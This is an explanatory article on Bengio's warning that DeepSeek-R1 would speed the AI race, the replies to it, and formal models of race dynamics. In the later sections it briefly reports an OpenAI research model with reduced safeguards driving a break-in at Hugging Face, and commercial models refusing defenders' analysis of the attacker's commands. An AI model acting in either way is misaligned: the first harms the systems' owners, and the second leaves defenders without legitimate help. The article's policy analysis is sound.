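# Bengio's warning that DeepSeek-R1 would intensify the AI race, and the replies to it

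## DeepSeek-R1 and the case for celebrating it, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, released a large language model called DeepSeek-R1. On tests of mathematics, programming and science it did about as well as o1, a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and charged for access, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1, alter it and build products on it. Many researchers and investors welcomed this as a victory for openness. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chaired an international report on AI safety, warned that R1 would intensify the race between AI developers and draw their attention away from safety.

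### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced it together with a technical paper and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The main release was R1's weights, the 671 billion numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and modify these weights, which makes R1 an open-weight model. DeepSeek released them under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use, and also allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers.

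The paper describes the training in some detail. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that the company had put out a month earlier, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the algorithm then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

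A = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the positive attempts more likely and the negative ones less likely, over thousands of steps. The team gave the model no examples of good reasoning at this stage, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To fix this in R1, the team added several thousand readable examples at the start and further rounds of training afterwards.

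The scores below cover every benchmark on which Guo and colleagues list both R1 and o1.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | general knowledge (%) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | reasoning over long texts (F1 score) | 92.2 | 90.2 |
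| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems (%) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests (percentile) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |

In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the research group Epoch AI counted o1 ahead on 6 of the 11 benchmarks. Two of those six measure the same Codeforces contests in different ways, so the result is close to a draw. There are still reasons to lean towards o1. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, and it took o1's figures from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Epoch AI concluded that o1 was probably still a little better overall, and put DeepSeek about six months behind the American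 companies building the most capable general-purpose models. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January in the ranking that corrected for style.

OpenAI's o1 cost developers about 27 times as much to use as R1. Developers pay for such models by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, compared with $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. The Epoch AI analysis attributed most of the difference to profit margins rather than to more efficient technology, because OpenAI sold o1 far above cost and DeepSeek sold R1 close to cost.

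### Open weights and "open source"

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", and most people in the debate did the same. The label comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code, the form in which programmers write a program. A language model has no exact counterpart to source code. Its weights are produced by training, and someone who has them can run and adjust the model but cannot see what went into it or rebuild it from scratch. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, wrote a separate one for AI because it was unclear what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was, according to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

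R1 falls short of that definition. DeepSeek did not publish the model's training data. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who help run an index of model openness, called DeepSeek's models "at best" open-weight because crucial parts of the training process also stayed private. The Open Source Initiative's *If DeepSeek wants to be a real disruptor* (2025) adds that DeepSeek had not shared its code either. DeepSeek's announcement does mention code under the MIT License; presumably the announcement referred to code for running the model, and the article to code for training it.

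The missing data is a serious gap for a scientist who wants to check how R1 got its abilities, but it matters much less to a competitor, who could learn enough from the weights and the description of the method. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) pointed out in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning* that DeepSeek had disclosed far more about its method than OpenAI had about o1. This kind of openness is also hard to reverse or police. In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that further training of a public model could undo its safety protections.

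### The market shock and the six-million-dollar figure

Financial markets reacted a week later. On Monday 27 January, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history according to NBC DFW. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 3% (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Investors had assumed that leading models required enormous spending on chips, but DeepSeek appeared to have built one for less than $6 million, which McKenna put at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of developing o1.

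The $5.576 million figure is for DeepSeek-V3, R1's predecessor. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers V3's official training run and explicitly excludes earlier research and trial experiments. In January, DeepSeek had given no figure for the additional training that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated that cost at about $1 million, and the later revision of the R1 paper put it at $294,000.

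The two stages together cost around $6 million in chip time, and Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated it. That figure excludes nearly everything else a company needs before it can carry out such a run, including salaries and failed experiments. NBC Connecticut reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's costs over its whole history at well above $500 million. Comparing $6 million with the full development cost of o1 therefore means comparing a final run with a whole programme. R1 showed that a company with less money than OpenAI could come close to it, but not that anyone with $6 million could do the same.

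### The case for celebration

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave the best-known statement of the case on 24 January. Kellogg's *what's this?* preserved the full text. LeCun wrote that people who concluded from DeepSeek's results that China was overtaking the United States were misreading them, and that the correct reading was: "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He said DeepSeek had drawn on earlier published work, including Meta's PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, and Llama, a family of open-weight models, and had then added its own ideas and published them. "Because their work is published and open source, everyone can profit from it," he wrote.

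LeCun was plainly right that others could profit from DeepSeek's work, but his claim that open-weight models were "surpassing" closed ones goes beyond the evidence of the time, which showed R1 matching o1 at best. Davies (2025), in *'War rooms,' data theft allegations and open source*, also reported that OpenAI said it had some evidence of Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. Guo and colleagues later wrote that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of that training. If closed models contributed to R1 in this way, it is a less clear win for openness than LeCun suggested. LeCun was also not neutral, since Meta had staked its AI strategy on Llama.

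Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor who had been advising Donald Trump, was more effusive. Fox Business' *Silicon Valley praising Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* collected posts in which he called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen and, "as open source, a profound gift to the world". On 26 January he also called it "AI's Sputnik moment". That comparison is at odds with calling R1 a gift, because Americans remember Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, more as the fright that began the space race.

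On 31 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a question about openness on Reddit. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) describes it as a question about publishing research, while Willison (2025) describes it as one about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different "open source strategy". He qualified this more than the headlines implied, adding that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority. Another answer in the same session has more bearing on Bengio's argument, which depends on the gap in capability between the front-runner and its nearest rival. Altman said that OpenAI would go on producing better models, but with "less of a lead" than in previous years.

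### What supporters expected to gain

The most immediate benefit was access to the model. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were all offering R1 to their customers by early February, even though Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Businesses could also run the model on their own machines to keep their data away from DeepSeek, which mattered to those that distrusted the company's ties to China.

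Low prices seemed likely to widen that access further. A banker at Wells Fargo told Schwartz and Garfinkle that young companies were calling to ask how they could use the new model. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, predicted a surge in new applications. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people burned more coal when steam engines became more efficient, because they found so many new uses for the engines. He thought the same was true of AI and concluded that governments should not restrict open models. His firm invests in companies that would buy cheap AI, so it stood to gain from that policy.

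LeCun emphasized shared research, and others explained how it would work. William Falcon, whose company Lightning AI sells tools for training and running AI models, told Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would adopt DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately, if they had not already. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, gave the reason in a remark to the *New York Times*, reproduced in Open Source Ecology's *Open AI*: companies racing one another do best to publish their code and so "accelerate the rate of progress". Delangue meant this as praise, but he was nearly describing what worried Bengio, since a method that every laboratory can copy within days speeds up all of them and leaves none far ahead.

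The last hope was that R1 would make power over AI less concentrated. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Goldman that the closed companies had only "momentary advantages" and no lasting protection from competitors. Capacity's *Meta’s AI chief* reported LeCun's view that open models were the way to AI tools that serve people of all languages and cultures. Lina Khan, who had led the US competition regulator under President Biden, was sceptical of calls for the government to bolster American AI companies in response to DeepSeek, according to NYU Stern's *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025). Even among R1's admirers, there was doubt about how far it had reduced the large companies' power. A researcher at Hugging Face told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic were not in deep trouble, because their real strength lay in the products they built around their models.

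### The Safety Report and the Paris Summit

During this argument, Bengio was completing the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a survey of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers can reduce them. Thirty countries had agreed on such a report at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the British government, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. About 100 experts wrote it, with advice from a panel nominated by those countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) summarises the report's risks as malicious use, malfunctions (including the loss of human control over AI) and wider effects on society such as unemployment. By design, the report recommends no policies. The British government published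 it on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 came out.

LeCun's post was by then five days old and came before Bengio's warning about R1, so it was not a reply to him. LeCun was arguing with people who saw R1 as a Chinese victory over America, and he did not discuss safety. Bengio's argument nevertheless opposed the view in LeCun's post.

The Report was intended for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Summit was the next in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul in 2024, and it brought together political leaders and the heads of technology companies. With DeepSeek on their minds, several executives told CNBC at the Summit that China was now a serious competitor in AI, though most of them thought the danger to OpenAI was limited for the time being (Newsio, *‘Game on’*, 2025).

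## Bengio's warning and the reasoning behind it, January and February 2025

Bengio gave his warning about R1 in an interview that the *Guardian* ran on 29 January 2025, the day the Safety Report came out. He said R1 would mean "a closer race", which was usually bad for safety. He reasoned that a competitor that believes it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to stay ahead, while competitors that believe they are level have to speed up and may give safety less attention.

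A week later, in London to receive an engineering prize, Bengio was less guarded. He told Sky News that military and economic races lead to "cutting corners on ethics, cutting corners on responsibility and on safety", and added, "It's unavoidable." *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) presents the race as a result of the panic over DeepSeek. Bengio's quoted remarks are about races in general, though, and include a cause unrelated to R1. He said that more powerful systems are worth more money, and that people who want to sell a product do not want to talk about its risks.

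On 6 February Bengio presented the Safety Report at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The news agency AFP covered the event in a story that Free Malaysia Today published as *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety". He called for stricter international regulation and more research on safety, which received only "a tiny fraction" of the money going into AI. That was also true before R1, so it shows how little safety work there was to lose rather than any effect of DeepSeek.

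### Competitive pressure in the Safety Report

Bengio gave the *Guardian* his warning about R1 in a personal capacity. The main text of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was finished on 5 December 2024, more than six weeks before DeepSeek released the model. Bengio, as chair, then added a note on later developments. Most of it concerns o3, a newer OpenAI model, and it mentions R1 only as evidence that researchers were reducing the cost of letting a model compute for longer on each problem. The note does not connect R1 with a race. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the chair's views.

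The experts did cautiously accept the general idea behind the warning. They wrote that competitive pressure "may" lead companies to put less time and money into managing risks, and that governments may do the same when they see a conflict between risk reduction and international competition. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), explains the pressure on companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a model for more testing.

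### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the race objection looks like this:

1. A developer with a large lead can spend time on safety without losing its place.
2. R1 showed that the American developers' lead was small.
3. Developers that see a close rival speed up.
4. Developers that speed up give safety less time and attention.
5. Therefore R1 makes AI development less safe.

The claim about the lead is the best supported. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind, and Altman himself expected "less of a lead". The argument depends little on whether R1 changed the true gap or only revealed it, because developers act on what they believe about their rivals.

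A weakness in the claim about caution is that a developer with a large lead can be careful, but may equally well use the lead to make profits or get further ahead. R1 could reduce safety effort only if the front-runners had been using some of their lead for safety. How they behaved before and after R1 has to be checked against the record of 2025 and 2026.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people who are ahead take fewer risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.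 The researchers had predicted that the size of this risk and the players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. When they explored the data further, they found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and more often after their opponent had just chosen it.

This fits Bengio's account but only weakly supports it. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas Bengio is worried about disasters that affect everyone.

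### The race objection and the misuse objection

Bengio was concerned about the misuse of R1 as well as its effect on the AI race. In VinFuture's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, a later interview with the Vietnamese foundation that had given him its 2024 Grand Prize, he said that terrorists may use open-weight models like DeepSeek's for disinformation, cyberattacks or biological weapons if developers distribute them without limits. In the same answer, he added that DeepSeek's rise could push the AI superpowers into a contest in which they overlook safety.

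The misuse objection is about who holds the weights, and it would apply even if DeepSeek had no competitors. The race objection is about how strong the model is and who built it, so it would apply even if R1 refused every dangerous request and nobody could remove the refusals. Keeping the weights private would largely address the worry about terrorists, but it would not restore OpenAI's lead.

The two objections also call for different evidence. On misuse, the Report describes a broad consensus that an open-weight model should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. It also notes that no one can recall weights once they are public. Neither point helps much in assessing a race, where the harm comes from how other companies respond.

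If DeepSeek had kept an equally good R1 on its own servers and sold access to it, as OpenAI did with o1, the benchmark scores would have been the same, and American developers would have learned the same thing about their lead. The race objection is therefore mostly an objection to a strong competitor, and it contradicts LeCun's praise of openness less directly than it first seems to. It is harder to say what openness itself adds, but there are at least three possibilities.

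R1's open weights made its ability more visible, since anyone could test the model on their own machines. The added visibility was probably small, because paying customers could also have tested a closed version of R1.

The open weights also helped to keep prices low. DeepSeek could have charged just as little for a closed model, then raised the price later. Because anyone can host the open model, other companies can undercut DeepSeek.

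The copying of methods seems more important, although its effect on OpenAI's lead is mixed. Laboratories far behind OpenAI could use DeepSeek's weights and paper to catch up, which put more companies near the front and may have shortened OpenAI's lead over them. But OpenAI could also read the paper, and it published much less itself, so DeepSeek's openness may have helped OpenAI stay ahead of DeepSeek.

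### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the University of Oxford, presents a simple model of an AI race. The model illustrates Bengio's reasoning, though he did not name it as his source. It shows how a smaller lead could reduce safety and what assumptions that result requires.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

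A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead, Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the front-runner win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

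s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The front-runner therefore chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the follower to overtake:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, the front-runner chooses s = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the lead falls to 0.2, s falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. This illustrates Bengio's argument that a front-runner as responsible as before will take fewer precautions when its lead shrinks.

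Under the same formula, a lead greater than e allows complete safety, so a front-runner with a very large lead can lose some of it without having to reduce safety. Nobody knows how to convert DeepSeek's six months into a value of Δ, so we cannot use the formula to determine whether OpenAI's lead was greater than e.

Enmity may also change along with the lead. LeCun told Clarke that R1 showed no one would dominate for long. If he was right, coming first is worth less and coming second is less disastrous, so e is lower. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. In the example, however, openness would have to cut e by about two thirds, from 0.8 to about 0.27, to make up for the smaller lead and keep safety where it was.

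The model also has a surprising result about information. The table shows the chance of disaster when e = 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The values for three teams come from putting n = 3 into the same formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0 | 1/3 (33%) |
| Only their own capability | 1/3 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) |
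| Everyone's capability | 5/12 (42%) | 17/32 (53%) |

Two teams that know nothing about either team's capability have no reason to cut safety, because the better chance of winning only just offsets the added risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large safety risks, and they seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team has to cut its precautions if a rival is close behind. In this example, the lead is below 1 three times out of four, and safety is incomplete in those cases.

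On these numbers, R1 did harm both by making capabilities public and by adding a contender. But when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

### How well the assumptions fit

The model has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. That fits a race towards one decisive invention better than a market in which several companies sell similar products, and it fits open weights even less well. If a follower, or someone who has modified a follower's system, can also cause a disaster, a careful front-runner does not protect anyone from them. Bengio's argument depends on the front-runner's caution mattering a great deal, and that caution matters less as more organisations have dangerous systems.

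The model also assumes that safety work slows development. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines this trade-off in economic terms. If a company can move resources freely between safety and other work, it will invest in safety only until the next dollar earns more elsewhere. In the worst case, competitors cut back on safety until winning is barely worth it, even with the advantages of being first.

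But safety can also benefit a company, since a good reputation may attract customers and staff. The Report acknowledges that concern for their reputation can make companies more careful than competition alone would suggest. Companies do face a trade-off when they have to choose between a month of testing and releasing a month earlier, but it is much weaker when the same work makes a model both safer and more reliable.

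Finally, everyone in the model chooses only once, so no team can slow down, see whether its rival does the same and then decide what to do next. Several recent models drop this assumption or change the available choices, and their results on the effect of a small lead are more mixed.

### Later models on the lead and the incentive to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also give each player a single choice, but between racing and pausing. The players are two states that want superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be many times the value of a safe victory, which Armstrong and colleagues did not allow.

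If the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), their formulas imply that a state level with its rival will pause while the rival races only if C is above about 8.9. With a lead of 0.2, C only has to be above about 1.4. This strongly supports the idea that a front-runner far ahead can be cautious.

The follower reacts in the opposite way. When the two states are level, each will join a pause if C is above about 1.6, but a state that is 0.2 behind will join only if C is above about 3.6. If C is 3 and the lead is 0.2, the front-runner pauses, the follower races and wins about 38% of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%. At the same C, two level states could either pause together with no risk or race with a 15% risk. A large lead therefore limits the risk when rivals do not trust each other, but may increase it when they do.

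*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also centers on trust. In its model, two firms advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. While the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, or if each thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, they may both continue until disaster. Firms in close competition can therefore avoid disaster in this model, but they need a way to check on each other.

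*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, and the danger grows as the leading firm moves further ahead of that research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The paper compares two patterns, always racing and keeping pace with safety research. Only racing is stable when the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable when the risk is above (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms may either race or keep pace. A leader may even pause to let its rival catch up, after which both advance slowly, so a shrinking lead can be a step towards restraint in this model.

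Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the table above, public knowledge of capabilities made disaster more likely; the result differs here because these firms can respond to what they see. DeepSeek published R1's weights and methods soon after training it, which may have made the race both closer and easier to monitor.

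Tan (2026) reaches the bleakest conclusion, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan considers a developer that must decide whether to deploy a system before its rival does. A catastrophe would cause both the same loss, whichever of them deployed the system, so the loss doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the chance of a safe result is one half, and the winner takes everything. Deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 12 when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, or 102 when it would mean a loss of 100. In both cases, the developer goes ahead once the prize exceeds 2, because going first is then better than going second.

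Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues because he assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk, so waiting saves no one. That assumption is false for a developer with a long lead, because if it waits, no one else can deploy yet. A rival like DeepSeek makes the assumption more plausible. This may be the best argument for Bengio's worry, since a developer that thinks restraint is useless has little reason to hold back.

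Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's prize, which gives them less reason to go first. In the interview with VinFuture, Bengio similarly wanted clearer liability for software, and he suggested that countries with advanced AI could offer others a share of the wealth in return for not building dangerous systems.

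## Replies from open-source advocates and others

Few of the remarks that amount to replies to Bengio were addressed to him. LeCun gave his view to the same reporter, while Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, were explaining R1 to the public. Only Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, disagreed with Bengio in person. Several of these people accepted more of his argument than their conclusions suggest.

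### Many competitors instead of one

LeCun and Bengio were in London in February 2025 to receive an engineering prize they shared, and Clarke put both men's views into one report for Sky News. LeCun said that large language models are not really intelligent, and that no machine understands the physical world nearly as well as a house cat does. His quoted remarks don't address companies cutting corners or any other step of the race objection, but they contradict its assumption that AI is dangerous enough for a loss of safety work to matter.

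LeCun's own forecast weakens the point. He expected AI to have some aspects of human-level intelligence within three to five years, including robots that could do tasks nobody had trained them for. On that timetable, the safety habits companies formed in 2025 would start to matter by about 2028. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, Bengio thinks that people exaggerate the split among scientists over existential risk and that he and LeCun differ on the timeframe. Software can also do damage without understanding the physical world. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that an internal OpenAI research model, running with reduced safeguards during tests of its hacking ability, was the main driver of a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

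LeCun also argued that DeepSeek's success did not make the world less safe, because it showed that no one would dominate AI for long. Patrick Vallance, the British science minister, made a similar point to Sky News, saying he expected many companies in the field and thought "single-point dominance" unlikely. Both men accepted that R1 had shrunk the lead and counted this as a benefit. They were concerned about monopoly, which is a real danger, but ending a monopoly doesn't give anyone more time to test a model.

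Another developer may well make the race harder to slow. According to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, the heads of all the main AI companies would like to "disarm", but none can do so alone because competitors would overtake their company and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the "unilateralist's curse": when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. A sixth developer raises it to 47%. In practice, developers read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes, so an extra one probably adds less risk than this, but it is hard to see how it could make a race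 easier to slow.

### What withholding a model achieves

LeCun's last point was that if the United States "decides to clam up" about AI, innovation will happen elsewhere. Bengio had not proposed that America keep AI to itself, but the remark still bears on his argument, because a front-runner that spends longer on safety also keeps its model from everyone else for longer.

Commey models this question. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish them at once, with or without safeguards. If it withholds the weights, other groups look for a substitute, which they might get by theft, by distillation or from a foreign release. Each group finds one at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Compared with withholding, immediate release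 increases a group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is the model's usefulness to the group, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718 (not the enmity of the earlier model), and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, then at the one-year mark its release adds 39% of the model's full value for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Small-time criminals have almost no other source, so they gain nearly all of that value. Withholding the model therefore hinders amateurs much more than it hinders a rival state or company.

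This doesn't settle whether to publish. Commey ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The best option was publishing with safeguards in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the AI model private in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. With wider ranges for the assumptions, keeping the AI model private rose to 32.3%, almost level with publishing with safeguards. Nobody has measured the inputs, so these percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the odds that each option is best.

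In these terms, R1 raised the rate at which several groups could find a substitute, and Commey concludes that it shortened any advantage the United States had from withholding models alone. The effect shows up in the head start for defenders, which works only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

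where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. With μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and a one-year head start, defenders succeed 70% of the time. If rival laboratories publish similar models and λ rises to 4, they succeed 38% of the time.

LeCun did not mention that, if someone else will soon publish an equally good model, holding one back to make it safer achieves little, just as secrecy does. This gives a developer one more reason not to wait, as in Tan's model. But Commey's calculation starts from a finished AI model, so it cannot show how much safety work a developer would do beforehand.

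### Finding faults in the open

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to the UK, was an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2025. On 10 February she and Bengio sat on a panel at an event alongside the Paris Summit. She thanked him for a "very, very long" report, which she had not finished reading. She said that models anyone can inspect offer better chances to find and solve problems, while the secrecy of the large American companies "makes people nervous" (BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*).

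Bengio replied that openness also makes the technology available to criminals. But he conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. Fu's own article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), gives the same account of his answer, so he almost certainly made the concession.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, supports the argument that openness allows outside scrutiny. The study examined the reasoning that R1 writes out, which outsiders could not do with o1 because OpenAI had hidden its reasoning. It found that R1 tends to return to approaches it has already tried, and that each problem has a best length of reasoning, beyond which accuracy falls. It also found that R1 was more likely than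 V3 to produce harmful information. Anyone deciding whether to use R1 would want to know that, and the researchers could report it without relying on DeepSeek to do so.

Open weights deserve only part of the credit, because a company can show a model's reasoning while keeping the weights private. Marjanović and colleagues note that Google later did this with Gemini 2.5. Finding a fault is also easier than fixing one, since DeepSeek can correct its next version but not the copies people have already downloaded.

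Openness can help with repairs as well as inspection. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, apparently because their safeguards treated them as an attack. The team finished the work on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Commey points out that this was not a controlled comparison, but it is a clear case of defenders using a model that no provider could withhold.

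These points partly answer the misuse objection, since the benefits to defenders must be weighed against the benefits to criminals. They are a much weaker answer to the race objection. Outside researchers can do further testing on an open-weight model without its developer's permission, which partly makes up for a hurried release. They cannot do the same for a closed model at OpenAI or Google, and Bengio worried that those companies would hurry too. Fu gave him some support, telling the panel that "when the pace is rapid, risky stuff occurs", and that the Chinese move faster than the West but with many problems.

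In the other half of her reply, Fu addressed the race, blaming poor relations between China and the United States for blocking joint work on safety. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, reports her saying that the two countries could always find a way to control the machine if they worked together, but that the machine would probably win if they could not. On this view, a small lead is dangerous mainly because the competitors are enemies. This fits the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the front-runner's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity.

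Fu blamed American efforts to hold back Chinese technology. Amodei, however, told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk he had heard that the Chinese side showed little interest when American officials went to discuss AI safety. Neither Fu nor Amodei is neutral, and Amodei said he was not in those delegations. Fu and Bengio agreed that the countries needed to cooperate, but Fu told the panel that many people were not optimistic about it.

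### Sharing as a way to compete

Delangue was not answering Bengio when he praised code-sharing in the *New York Times*. He did not dispute the race objection's reasoning that developers would speed up, or discuss how the added speed might affect safety.

Hugging Face wrote in *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) that R1 had lowered a technical barrier, because other teams could reuse its reasoning instead of training a huge model from scratch. R1's success also persuaded Chinese companies that they could build such models. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold. According to Hugging Face, the companies had no agreement with one another but competed along similar lines because they had similar limits on computing power and money.

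This is good evidence that sharing drew more companies into the race. It doesn't measure how fast the best models improved, since a release can be a small variant of an existing model, or how carefully anyone tested the releases. Hugging Face also benefits from having more models on its site.

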